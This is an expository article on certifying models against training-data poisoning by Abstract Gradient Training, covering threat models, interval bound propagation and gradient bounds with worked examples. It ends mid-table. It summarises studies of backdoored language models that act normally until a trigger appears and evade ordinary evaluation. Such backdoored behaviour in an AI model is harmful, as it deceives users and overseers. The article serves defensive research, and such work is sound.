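# Bounding every model that poisoned training data could produce: abstract interpretation of gradient-based training

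## Poisoned training data, gradient descent and guaranteed bounds

Data poisoning means altering, adding or removing training data to change the resulting model. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the formula fits a collection of examples. Anyone who can tamper with some of the examples can therefore influence the parameters and the model's later behaviour. Since 2024 researchers have published ways to compute, alongside an ordinary training run, a region of parameter space that contains every model a given attacker could have produced. If every model in that region labels a test image correctly, that attacker could not have made the trained model mislabel it. Of these methods, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), developed mainly at Imperial College London, covers the widest range of attackers. It combines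 the standard training algorithm for neural networks with abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for proving facts about computer programs.

### What attackers want from poisoned data

Poisoning is possible because developers seldom write, and often cannot check, the data they train on. Spam filters are an old example, since they learn partly from reports that spammers can send too. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported masses of spam emails as "not spam", trying to shift the boundary Gmail's filter had learned between spam and ordinary mail. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but gave no figure for how much extra spam got through.

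Researchers usually sort attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to ruin the model in general. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs while the model goes on working elsewhere. The same group also built a targeted attack that stopped victims from receiving particular emails.

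The third aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves well until a trigger appears in its input and then errs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that such models read) for the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data hardly mattered, which is a good reason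 to describe an attacker by a budget n, the largest number of training examples the attacker may touch.

### How gradient descent carries the damage forward

Neural networks learn by minibatch stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out for each one how a slight change in every parameter would change the model's error, averages the results, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the error. Then it takes the next batch. In symbols, step t is

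$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha}{|B_t|} \sum_{i \in B_t} g_i, \qquad \text{where } g_i = \nabla_\theta\, L\big(f(x_i, \theta_{t-1}),\, y_i\big).$$

Here θ is the list of all parameters, f(x, θ) is the model's output on input x, and y is the correct label. The loss L measures how far the output is from the label. The gradient gᵢ contains the slope of the loss on example i with respect to each parameter, and ∇ means taking those slopes. Bₜ is the batch, |Bₜ| is the number of examples in it, and α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

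A one-parameter model illustrates how a poisoned example affects training. The model is f(x, θ) = θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², learning rate 0.1 and batch size one, so the gradient is x(θx − y). Training starts at θ = 0, and the first example is x = 1 with label y = 1. Its gradient is −1, so θ moves to 0.1. If an attacker changes the label to −1, the gradient is +1 and θ moves to −0.1. The second example, x = 2 with label 2, is clean in both runs, but its gradient is −3.6 in the clean run and −4.4 in the poisoned one because the gradient depends on the current θ. The clean run ends at θ = 0.46 and the poisoned run at θ = 0.34. Any method that bounds the effect of poisoning therefore has to account for both the poisoned examples and the changed gradients of all the clean examples that follow.

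Stochastic gradient descent normally picks the starting parameters and the order of the examples at random. Once these are fixed, along with settings such as the learning rate, the same dataset always produces the same parameters. Training is then a function M that takes a dataset D and returns parameters θ = M(D). The run on the unaltered dataset is called the nominal run. The set T(D) contains every dataset that the attacker could produce from D. The problem is to show that some property, such as the correct labelling of a given image, holds for M(D′) for every D′ in T(D).

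### Why neither testing nor enumeration settles the matter

Attacking one's own training run with the best known methods and measuring the damage gives a lower limit on the worst case, since an attacker can do at least that much harm. A defender wants an upper limit, which failed attacks can't establish, however many are tried, because the next attack may be better. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, the first AGT paper, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting "arms race", in which defenders respond to each known attack and attackers then find a way around the defence.

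Testing the finished model is no more reliable, especially for detecting backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested language models with a backdoor planted during pretraining. On a benchmark of ordinary prompts without the trigger, models of every size produced the malicious output 0.0% of the time at every later stage of training. Their general ability also matched that of clean models, so an evaluator who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

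What about checking every dataset in T(D)? Suppose the training set holds 60,000 images, as the well-known MNIST collection of handwritten digits does, and the attacker may flip exactly ten labels. The number of ways to choose the ten images is

$$\binom{60000}{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{41}.$$

That would be the full count if there were only two classes. With ten digit classes, each chosen image can take any of nine wrong labels, which multiplies the count by 9¹⁰, to about 5.8 × 10⁵⁰. A billion computers, each finishing a billion training runs per second, would need about five million billion years for the two-class count alone. Label flips are the easy case because there are finitely many of them. An attacker who can also shift pixel brightness by any small amount has a continuum of datasets to choose from.

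Even small datasets can also produce too many possible models to train one by one. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) studied models that classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. They assumed that an attacker may have contributed some of the training points, so the honest dataset is the one without them. If up to two of 13 points may be malicious, there are 78 + 13 + 1 = 92 trees to train. If up to ten of 1,000 may be, there are about 10²³. Their tool Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the prediction for one MNIST image of a seven would stay the same if up to 192 training points were removed, a claim about roughly 10⁴³² datasets. Antidote ran the learning algorithm once, on a compact description of all these datasets, instead of training on each one.

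### Computing with enclosing shapes

That technique is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977 as a theory of program analysis. Program analysis poses the same difficulty, because a programmer wants to know that a program never fails, but it may receive more inputs than anyone could run it on. Abstract interpretation replaces the set of values a variable might take with a simple shape that encloses the set, then runs the program on these shapes.

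Take a program that reads a whole number between 0 and 100, doubles it, adds 5, and uses the result to look up an entry in a table with positions 0 to 299. Could the lookup ever fall off the end? Written as intervals, the calculation is

$$[0, 100] \;\to\; [0, 200] \;\to\; [5, 205].$$

The last interval lies inside the table, so the lookup is safe for all 101 inputs, and one short calculation has replaced 101 runs.

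Interval arithmetic adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. It subtracts [c, d] from [a, b] by taking the worst case at each end, which gives [a − d, b − c]. To multiply the two, it computes the products ac, ad, bc and bd and keeps the smallest and the largest. A function that never decreases, such as the ReLU used in many neural networks (it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone), needs evaluating only at the two ends.

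These rules all meet one requirement, which *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) states for any operation g and its abstract version G. If a value u lies in the shape U, then g(u) must lie in G(U). G(U) may contain points that no real input reaches, but it must contain every point that a real input does reach. If every operation in a chain meets the requirement, so does the whole chain, because each true value starts inside its shape and remains inside the resulting shape after every step. This is why the method extends to calculations as long as a training run.

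Interval arithmetic can give bounds that include values a function never takes. For x in [1, 3], x(4 − x) takes values from 3 to 4, but interval arithmetic gives 4 − [1, 3] = [1, 3] for the second factor and [1, 3] × [1, 3] = [1, 9] for the product. The upper limit of 9 would need x to be 3 in the first factor and 1 in the second, which the rules allow because they treat the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Writing the same function as 4 − (x − 2)² gives the exact range, since x − 2 lies in [−1, 1], its square in [0, 1], and the result in [3, 4]. The looseness of the bounds therefore depends on how the function is written as well as on the function itself.

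An analysis is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. The calculation that gave [1, 9] is sound, and it correctly shows that x(4 − x) stays below 10. It is incomplete because it cannot confirm that x(4 − x) also stays below 5. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, gives debugging as an example of an unsound method because it leaves out some executions of the program. Testing only known poisoning attacks is also unsound because it leaves out other attacks. Incomplete methods can produce false alarms. When a sound but incomplete method fails to certify a model, the model may be vulnerable, or the shapes may be too loose to prove that it is safe.

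No automatic tool can always finish and be both sound and complete for programs in general, because, as Cousot points out, program proofs are undecidable. That limit does not apply to a training run with a fixed number of steps, but an exact answer is still very hard to compute. Lorenz and colleagues note that certifying even one prediction of one finished network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and training consists of many forward and backward passes through the network. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) obtains sound and complete answers for small linear models by writing the tampering, the training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. For anything larger, the practical choice is to keep soundness and give up completeness.

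The choice of shape, or abstract domain, determines how much precision is lost. Intervals on several variables form a box, which takes little memory to store and little computation to update but cannot represent two variables rising and falling together. Octagons add limits on sums and differences of pairs of variables. General polyhedra can express any set of linear relations but require much more memory and computation.

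### From programs to training runs

A trained neural network is a long but simple program, and *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) analyses it as one. In one example, the input is an image of the digit 8 in which an attacker may brighten any of 84 pixels. With 64-bit numbers, that allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images. AI2 encloses them all in one zonotope (a restricted kind of polyhedron), propagates it through the network layer by layer, and checks whether every point in the final shape corresponds to the answer "8". The version of this technique that uses plain intervals is called interval bound propagation (IBP). In all this work only the input is uncertain, because training has finished and each weight (a parameter that multiplies an input to a layer) is a known number.

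Bayesian neural networks introduced uncertain weights by keeping a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Wicker and colleagues let both the weights and the inputs range over intervals. This requires only a small change to IBP. Each product of a weight and an input to its layer now has two uncertain factors, so its extremes lie among the four products of their interval endpoints. The purpose was still to study a network after training. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) looks for boxes of weights in which every network is safe, and adds up their probabilities to get a lower limit on the chance that the network is robust. Poisoning calls for almost the same calculation, except that the box of weights must be derived from the ways the attacker could interfere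 with training.

Antidote analysed training in 2019, but for decision trees, which suit abstract interpretation well. The algorithm that builds them works mostly with counts of examples, and a single prediction depends on only one path down the tree. Gradient descent is harder to analyse because every example can affect every parameter at every step. Two groups applied abstract interpretation to it in June 2024. Lorenz and colleagues give two reasons why this is harder than certifying predictions: the attacker can influence many data points at once, and the calculation is far deeper, with a forward and a backward pass for each data point, usually repeated over several rounds through the data. Their method, FullCert, covers an attacker who may make small changes to every training example and to the test input. The AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues instead limits how many examples the attacker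 may touch, and allows either small changes to those examples or the insertion of arbitrary ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to the removal and substitution of data, which also matter for privacy and for requests to delete a person's records.

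## Which datasets the attacker can produce, and which models follow

A certificate against poisoning covers only the datasets in T(D), so what it guarantees depends on the definition of that set. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, defines it for three attackers. Here D contains N examples, each with features x and a label y, and a tilde marks anything the attacker may have altered.

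### Bounded changes, removal and substitution

The bounded attacker may pick up to n examples and change each of them by a limited amount. Write I for the positions of the chosen examples. A dataset belongs to T(D) if

$$|I| \le n, \qquad \|\tilde x_i - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde y_i - y_i\|_q \le \nu \quad \text{for every } i \in I,$$

and every example outside I is unchanged. The double bars denote norms, which measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one entry, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm (a norm in name only) counts the entries that changed at all. With p = ∞ and ε = 0.01, the attacker may shift every pixel of a chosen image by up to 0.01.

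Label flipping is the case ε = 0, q = 0 and ν = 1. The features stay fixed, and the attacker may change the label to any other class, because any change to the label counts as one under the ℓ0 norm. If the classes were the digits 0 to 9, the ℓ∞ norm with ν = 1 would let the attacker turn a 3 into a 2 or a 4 but not into an 8.

The removal attacker deletes up to n examples:

$$\tilde D = D \setminus S, \qquad |S| \le n.$$

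A deleted example leaves a gap in its batch, and the other examples keep their places. The substitution attacker deletes a set S and puts an equally large set of arbitrary new examples in its place:

$$\tilde D = (D \setminus S) \cup \tilde S, \qquad |S| = |\tilde S| \le n.$$

The new examples can be arbitrary. AGT can handle this attacker only if training clips each example's gradient, because otherwise a single example could move the parameters any distance.

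Other attackers fit the same scheme. FullCert's attacker, who may slightly change the features of every training example, is the bounded attacker with n = N and ν = 0. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) allows a wide range of constraints linking the clean dataset to the altered one. These can describe an attacker who can raise a feature but not lower it, or one who cannot change the examples of a particular class. Both methods keep the number of examples fixed, so neither covers an attacker who removes examples.

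If one attacker can produce every dataset that another can, a certificate against the first also holds against the second. Raising n, ε or ν only adds to the datasets an attacker can produce. For p ≥ 1, an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows every change that an ℓp limit of ε allows, because no single feature can move further than the total ℓp distance. AGT's interval calculations therefore treat every such limit as an ℓ∞ limit. This can allow much larger changes than the original limit. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the corners of the ℓ∞ box are √784 = 28 times as far from the original image as an ℓ2 limit of the same ε allows.

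A substitution attacker can produce every dataset that a bounded attacker can, because changing an example slightly is the same as replacing it with a slightly altered copy. Sosnin and colleagues say that substitution generalises removal too. This is true of AGT's calculation if both use the same clipping, but not strictly true of the datasets, because removal leaves fewer than N examples and substitution leaves exactly N. AGT's calculation lets a substitute have any gradient within the clipping limits, including the average gradient of the remaining examples, which gives the same batch average as a deletion. When they compared attackers on 3,000 points from the half-moons dataset (two interleaved crescents of points, one for each class), removal gave the tightest bounds and substitution the loosest.

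### What the attacker knows, and which dataset the defender has

The first AGT paper, by Sosnin and colleagues, assumes an attacker who knows everything about training: the architecture, the initial parameters, the data, the order of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. The attacker can change only the data, while the initial parameters, the order and the settings remain those of the nominal run. Full knowledge helps the attacker choose the most harmful dataset in T(D) but does not enlarge T(D), so a certificate that holds for all of T(D) also covers attackers who know less.

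The definition of T(D) starts from a clean dataset D, but a defender usually has only the dataset they received, D̃, which may already contain poison. This makes little difference for bounded changes and substitutions, because both are reversible. If n changes turn D into D̃, then n changes turn D̃ back into D, so D lies in T(D̃). Therefore, if every model trained on a dataset in T(D̃) gives an image the same label, the model trained on D gives it that label too.

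A removal certificate for the data in hand protects against insertions, as in the decision-tree work of Drews and colleagues, because deleting the inserted examples restores the clean dataset. It doesn't protect against an attacker who has already deleted examples, because further deletion can't restore them.

### The reachable set and the theorem

The reachable set contains the parameters with which training ends on some dataset in T(D):

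$$R = \{\, M(\tilde D) : \tilde D \in T(D) \,\}.$$

In the earlier example, the one-parameter model f(x, θ) = θx is trained on x = 1 with label 1 and then on x = 2 with label 2. If the attacker may reverse the sign of at most one label, training ends at θ = 0.46 with clean labels, 0.34 with the first label reversed, or −0.34 with the second reversed. The reachable set is therefore {−0.34, 0.34, 0.46}.

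A valid parameter bound is any region Θ that contains the whole reachable set, so that

$$M(\tilde D) \in \Theta \qquad \text{for every } \tilde D \in T(D).$$

In the example, the smallest valid interval is [−0.34, 0.46]. The interval [−10, 10] is also valid but nearly useless. Sosnin and colleagues first stated the definition for boxes, with one interval per parameter, and later extended it to regions of any shape. *MIBP-Cert* uses the box version.

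Now let J(θ) be any quantity that the attacker wants to make large, such as the model's average error on a test set. The theorem on which the whole approach rests is

$$\max_{\tilde D \in T(D)} J\big(M(\tilde D)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta).$$

To prove it, take any dataset D̃ in T(D). Because Θ is valid, M(D̃) lies in Θ, so J(M(D̃)) is no larger than the greatest value of J on Θ. This is true of every dataset in T(D), and hence of the one that serves the attacker best. (If J has no greatest value, the same argument works with least upper bounds.)

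The proof uses no property of neural networks, gradients or J. The difficult work is finding a small region and proving that it is valid. The theorem is useful because it replaces a search over a huge number of datasets with a search over one region of parameter space, and work on Bayesian neural networks had already produced methods for that kind of search. Because the region does not depend on J, one training run with bounds can answer many questions, about overall accuracy or about a single image. For a single image, J can be set to 1 if the model mislabels it and 0 otherwise. If the maximum of J over Θ is 0, no attack in the threat model can cause the mistake.

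### Models that no dataset produces

The reverse inequality can fail, because Θ usually contains parameters outside the reachable set. The interval [−0.34, 0.46] contains θ = 0, a model that outputs zero for every input, and none of the three datasets produces it. Whether such extra models affect the bound depends on J. If the attacker wants a large squared error on the first example, J(θ) = (θ − 1)², the worst point of the interval is −0.34, which is reachable, so the bound of about 1.80 is exact. If the attacker instead wants a model that hardly responds to its input, say with |θ| below 0.1, the attack is impossible, but the certificate fails because the interval contains such models.

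With several parameters, a box can also include corners that the attacker can't reach. If the only reachable pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest box around them is the unit square. The attacker can make the sum of the two parameters at most 1, but the box gives a bound of 2 because it includes (1, 1).

Sosnin and colleagues examined this effect in a case small enough to check completely. They trained a classifier with ten parameters on 128 half-moons points, allowed the attacker to flip one label, and retrained the model for every possible flip. They then calculated the exact interval for each parameter by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Each end of each interval was reached by some flip, so no smaller box would have been valid. Even so, the area of the plane where the box certified the predictions was slightly smaller than the area where no flip could change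 them. The difference arises only because the box includes combinations of parameter values that never occur together.

Nobody can retrain a large model on every dataset in T(D), so the only way to check the bounds is to attack it. On a network that predicts household electricity consumption, Sosnin and colleagues altered the features of 2,000 examples in each batch by up to 0.02, choosing the changes to push particular parameters in particular directions. The poisoned runs stayed inside the boxes and close to the clean run, while the boxes extended further. It is hard to say how much of the remaining space is unreachable, because they picked the 2,000 examples at random and a stronger attack might have reached more of it.

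Lorenz and colleagues point out that computing the tightest bounds is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Even the tightest box would still contain unreachable corners, as the half-moons case shows.

### Is the budget per batch or per dataset?

AGT calculates its intervals one training batch at a time. At each batch, it allows for the worst that n poisoned examples could do, without tracking which examples the attacker has already poisoned, so n is strictly a limit per batch.

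A certificate for n poisoned examples per batch also holds for n poisoned examples in the whole dataset, because no batch can contain more than n of them. The final region is therefore valid whatever the batch size.

The bound still holds when training uses a poisoned example more than once. Training usually makes several passes through the data, called epochs, so over ten epochs one poisoned example affects ten updates. Each time, it counts as one of the n poisoned examples allowed in that batch, and the count does not carry over from one epoch to the next. The calculation also covers changes this attacker cannot make, such as altering the example differently in each epoch or switching to other examples. The counting requires that no batch contain the same example twice. This is true when each epoch splits the dataset into separate batches, but it can fail when a program draws examples with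 replacement.

Suppose a certificate allows for n poisoned examples per batch and the attacker has 2n. If n fall in one batch and n in another, neither batch exceeds the allowance and the certificate holds. It does not hold for every attack with 2n examples, because an attacker who knows the order of the data can choose examples that all fall in the same batch. Even if the examples are split evenly in the first epoch, they can end up in the same batch in the second if the order, though fixed in advance, changes between epochs. As Sosnin and colleagues note, a certificate about the entire dataset remains valid only for n modified points in that dataset.

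The electricity data is an exception. Sosnin and colleagues used batches of 10,000 from a dataset of about two million examples, and they describe n = 10,000 as the case in which an attacker may have poisoned all of the data. That is correct, because no attack can exceed the allowance once n equals the batch size. At n = 9,999, the general guarantee would drop to 9,999 poisoned examples, about half a percent of the dataset, because an attacker with one more could fill a whole batch.

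Batch size therefore has a large effect on how pessimistic the calculation is. With n = 10 and batches of 100, AGT treats a tenth of every batch as possibly poisoned, even if the attacker has only ten examples out of 60,000. In their MNIST experiment, Sosnin and colleagues put all 60,000 images in one batch and trained for three epochs. The per-batch and per-dataset limits are then equal, but the calculation is still pessimistic because it allows the attacker to choose a different set of n images in each epoch. Lorenz and colleagues write that both AGT and their own method support limits on the number of changed points only in this full-batch setting. For AGT that seems too strict, since the counting argument works for batches of any size, but small batches may well give bounds too loose to be useful.

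The half-moons calculation avoided the issue by giving each training example a single on-off variable that stayed the same through all the epochs, and requiring that at most n of these variables be on. This enforces the per-dataset limit exactly, but the calculation has to treat the entire training run as one problem.

### When poison falls at random

Many attackers can't see the order in which a developer will process the data. If the developer shuffles the examples at random, the poison spreads roughly evenly over the batches, and a certificate for n per batch may cover far more than n examples in total. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using statistical bounds on the chance that some batch exceeds its allowance. They do not work out this chance, but a standard count gives it. With K poisoned examples among N, and batches of size b that divide the dataset evenly, one epoch satisfies

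$$\Pr(\text{some batch holds more than } n) \;\le\; \frac{N}{b} \sum_{k=n+1}^{K} \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{b-k}}{\binom{N}{b}}.$$

The sum is the chance that a given batch receives too many poisoned examples, and N/b is the number of batches. Take N = 60,000, b = 1,000 and n = 10. If K = 120, each batch receives two poisoned examples on average, and the right-hand side is about 0.035%. A certificate that guarantees protection against only ten well-placed examples therefore also covers 120 randomly placed ones, except with probability below 0.04% per shuffle. With K = 600, however, the average is ten per batch, and some batch will almost certainly receive more.

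This guarantee is weaker because it depends on the attacker not knowing the order. If the training code uses a published random seed, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the order, and then only the limit of ten examples holds.

### Robustness to altered inputs, and influence estimates

Most work on certified robustness concerns a finished model whose input an attacker may alter. Lorenz and colleagues write the different guarantees in a way that makes them easy to compare. With 𝒮 for the set of altered versions of a test input x, and y for its correct label, they are

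$$\begin{aligned}
\text{altered inputs:} \quad & f(x', \theta) = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in \mathcal{S}, \text{ with } \theta \text{ fixed},\\
\text{poisoning:} \quad & f(x, \theta) = y \ \text{ for every } \theta \in R,\\
\text{both:} \quad & f(x', \theta) = y \ \text{ for every } \theta \in R \text{ and every } x' \in \mathcal{S}.
\end{aligned}$$

A guarantee against altered inputs does not imply one against poisoned training data, or vice versa. Suppose the one-parameter model classifies an input x by the sign of θx. The clean model, with θ = 0.46, classifies x = 1 and every input within 0.9 of it as positive, so it is very robust to altered inputs there. But reversing the second training label gives θ = −0.34, which makes x = 1 negative. Conversely, suppose the attacker can change only the first label, so θ is either 0.34 or 0.46. Both models classify x = 0.01 as positive, so poisoning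 cannot change the prediction, but moving the input by 0.02 can. A backdoor attack poisons the training data and also alters the input with a trigger, so a defence against it needs the combined guarantee.

Lorenz and colleagues warn that in much of the literature, "certified training" means using bounds during training to make the finished model resist altered inputs. Such training gives no guarantee about poisoned data.

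Influence functions are more relevant here because they estimate how removing certain training examples would change the model. They use a first-order approximation, which extends the slope at the current model in a straight line. Sosnin and colleagues note that these estimates take little compute but can be inaccurate for models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks.

The one-parameter model shows how a straight-line estimate can go wrong. Give the two training examples weights w and v, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. Training then ends at

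$$\theta = 0.1w + 0.4v - 0.04wv.$$

At w = v = 1 this is 0.46, and the slopes are 0.06 for w and 0.36 for v. Their sum gives an estimate that removing both examples would lower θ by 0.42, to 0.04. Removing them actually returns θ to its starting value of 0, a fall of 0.46. The estimate does not fully account for the last term, which exists because the first example changes the gradient of the second. Such an estimate can be too low, as it is here, so it cannot serve as an upper limit on damage. A valid parameter bound may be far too wide, but it contains the true result for every choice of up to n examples.

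## Bounding one example's gradient when the weights are uncertain

At each training step, AGT starts from a box that contains every parameter vector the attacker could have reached so far, and it must find a box for the next step. To do so, it first bounds each example's gradient on its own. For every parameter θⱼ it needs limits on

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde\theta_j}\, L\big(f(\tilde x, \tilde\theta),\, \tilde y\big) \quad \text{over all} \quad \tilde\theta \in [\theta_L, \theta_U], \quad \|\tilde x - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_q \le \nu.$$

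Setting ε = ν = 0 gives the gradient bounds for an example the attacker has not altered. Its gradient is still uncertain because earlier poisoning may have changed the weights. The bounded attacker chooses which examples to alter, so AGT must compute both sets of bounds for every example before combining them into an update.

Finding the exact limits is NP-hard in general, as Sosnin and colleagues point out in the first AGT paper. They instead compute looser limits by following the three stages of ordinary training: the forward pass, which produces the model's output; the derivative of the loss at that output; and the backward pass, which turns this derivative into a gradient for every weight. Each stage uses interval arithmetic, so the limits are sound but can be wider than necessary, as in the earlier example of x(4 − x).

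### The forward pass

A feed-forward network with K layers computes

$$\hat z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat z^{(k)}\big),$$

starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = x. The matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights of layer k, and the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ holds its biases, the constants added to each unit. The numbers ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾ are called pre-activations, and the last of them, ẑ⁽ᴷ⁾, is the output ŷ.

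When the network is finished and its weights are known, interval bound propagation (IBP) needs only the signs of the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, write the rule for one layer as

$$\hat z_L = W^+ z_L + W^- z_U + b, \qquad \hat z_U = W^+ z_U + W^- z_L + b,$$

where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight carries a lower limit to a lower limit, and a negative weight swaps the two.

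During training the weights are intervals too, as in the Bayesian networks described earlier, so the lower limit for unit i takes the smallest of the four endpoint products for each incoming connection:

$$\hat z_{L,i} = b_{L,i} + \sum_j \min\big\{ W_{L,ij}\, z_{L,j},\;\; W_{L,ij}\, z_{U,j},\;\; W_{U,ij}\, z_{L,j},\;\; W_{U,ij}\, z_{U,j} \big\}.$$

The upper limit uses the upper bias and the largest products. Applying ReLU to both ends gives the interval for z⁽ᵏ⁾. For a single unit in the first layer, these limits are exact when each feature can vary independently, because each weight and feature occurs only once in the sum. The limits become loose when two units that share an uncertain input feed into the same unit of the next layer.

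Taking four products for each connection separately would be slow on hardware designed for whole-matrix multiplication. Sosnin and colleagues use an algorithm by Siegfried Rump that stores each interval as a centre and a radius. If W has centre W_c and radius W_r, and z has centre z_c and radius z_r, the product has

$$\text{centre } W_c z_c, \qquad \text{radius } |W_c|\, z_r + W_r\big(|z_c| + z_r\big).$$

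Bounding a matrix product using centres and radii takes only a few ordinary matrix products, but the resulting interval can be 1.5 times as wide as the exact one. For [0, 2] × [0, 2], the method gives a centre of 1 and a radius of 3, so the interval is [−2, 4] instead of [0, 4].

### The derivative of the loss

For the squared error (ŷ − y)², the derivative with respect to the output is 2(ŷ − y). If the attacker can shift the label by up to ν, its limits are

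$$\big[\, 2(\hat y_L - y - \nu),\;\; 2(\hat y_U - y + \nu) \,\big].$$

Classifiers usually have one output score, or logit, per class. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\hat y_j - \hat y_i)},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. Its derivative with respect to score i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The probability pᵢ rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its limits are

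$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\hat y_{U,j} - \hat y_{L,i})} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\hat y_{L,j} - \hat y_{U,i})}.$$

The later AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues uses this formula. The first paper's version also includes class i in the sum, where its term should be exactly 1, and treats its score as if it could take two values at once. With two classes and both scores in [−1, 1], the first version gives an upper bound of 3.69 on a probability, while the corrected version gives [0.12, 0.88]. Both are sound, but the corrected version is tighter and therefore the better one to implement.

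If the attacker can change the label to any class, each yᵢ may be 0 or 1, so the derivative for score i lies between the lower limit on pᵢ minus 1 and the upper limit on pᵢ. If the attacker can only swap certain classes, only the intervals for those classes widen.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), is common for linear classifiers with two classes labelled −1 and 1. Its derivative is −y when yŷ is below 1 and 0 when yŷ is above 1. For y = 1, an output between 1.2 and 1.5 gives a derivative of 0, but an output between 0.8 and 1.5 gives the interval [−1, 0]. If the label can flip, the bound is the smallest interval that contains the derivatives for both labels. An output between 1.2 and 1.5 then gives [0, 1], because the flipped label makes the derivative 1. The later AGT paper lists [0, 1] as the interval for the label, which would suit labels coded as 0 and 1. For this loss the label interval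 must be [−1, 1], because [0, 1] leaves out the label −1.

### The backward pass

Back-propagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. Sosnin and colleagues run the usual equations with an interval in place of every number:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}} \big(z^{(k-1)}\big)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}},$$

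$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{(k-1)}} = \big(W^{(k)}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat z^{(k-1)}} = \mathrm{ReLU}'\big(\hat z^{(k-1)}\big) \circ \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{(k-1)}}.$$

The small circle means multiplying entry by entry. In the first equation, the gradient for a weight is the activation entering the connection times the derivative at the unit it leads to. Both factors are intervals, as are the weights in the third equation. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative pre-activations and 1 for positive ones. If the forward pass gives a pre-activation an entirely negative interval, the unit passes nothing back. If the interval is entirely positive, the derivative passes through unchanged. If it contains zero, the slope is the interval [0, 1].

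An uncertain input affects this calculation twice, first through the output and then as a factor in the first layer's gradients. An uncertain label affects only the loss derivative. In regression, therefore, shifting the features tends to widen the bounds more than shifting the label by the same amount. In classification, label changes tend to widen the bounds more, because a flip changes the label by a whole unit. When Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on the half-moons data, allowing five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing 200 slightly shifted inputs.

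They estimate that interval arithmetic takes no more than four times as much computation as the ordinary matrix operations, so the two passes together take about four times as much as an ordinary forward and backward pass. Training with bounds typically took less than twice as long as training without them, presumably because matrix multiplication takes up only part of the training time. The multiple does not depend on network size. The bounded attacker requires two interval calculations per example, one with the clean input and label and one with the altered ones.

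### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden ReLU unit, one output and no biases:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad \hat y = v h, \qquad L = (\hat y - y)^2.$$

The example is x = (2, 1) with label y = 2. In the nominal run the weights are w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.4 and v = 1.1, and earlier poisoning may have moved each by up to 0.1. The third column of the table is for the case where the example is clean. The fourth is for the case where the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.5 and the label by up to 0.1.

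| Quantity | Nominal | Clean example | Poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 0.6 | [0.3, 0.9] | [−0.15, 1.35] |
| Hidden unit h | 0.6 | [0.3, 0.9] | [0, 1.35] |
| Output ŷ = vh | 0.66 | [0.3, 1.08] | [0, 1.62] |
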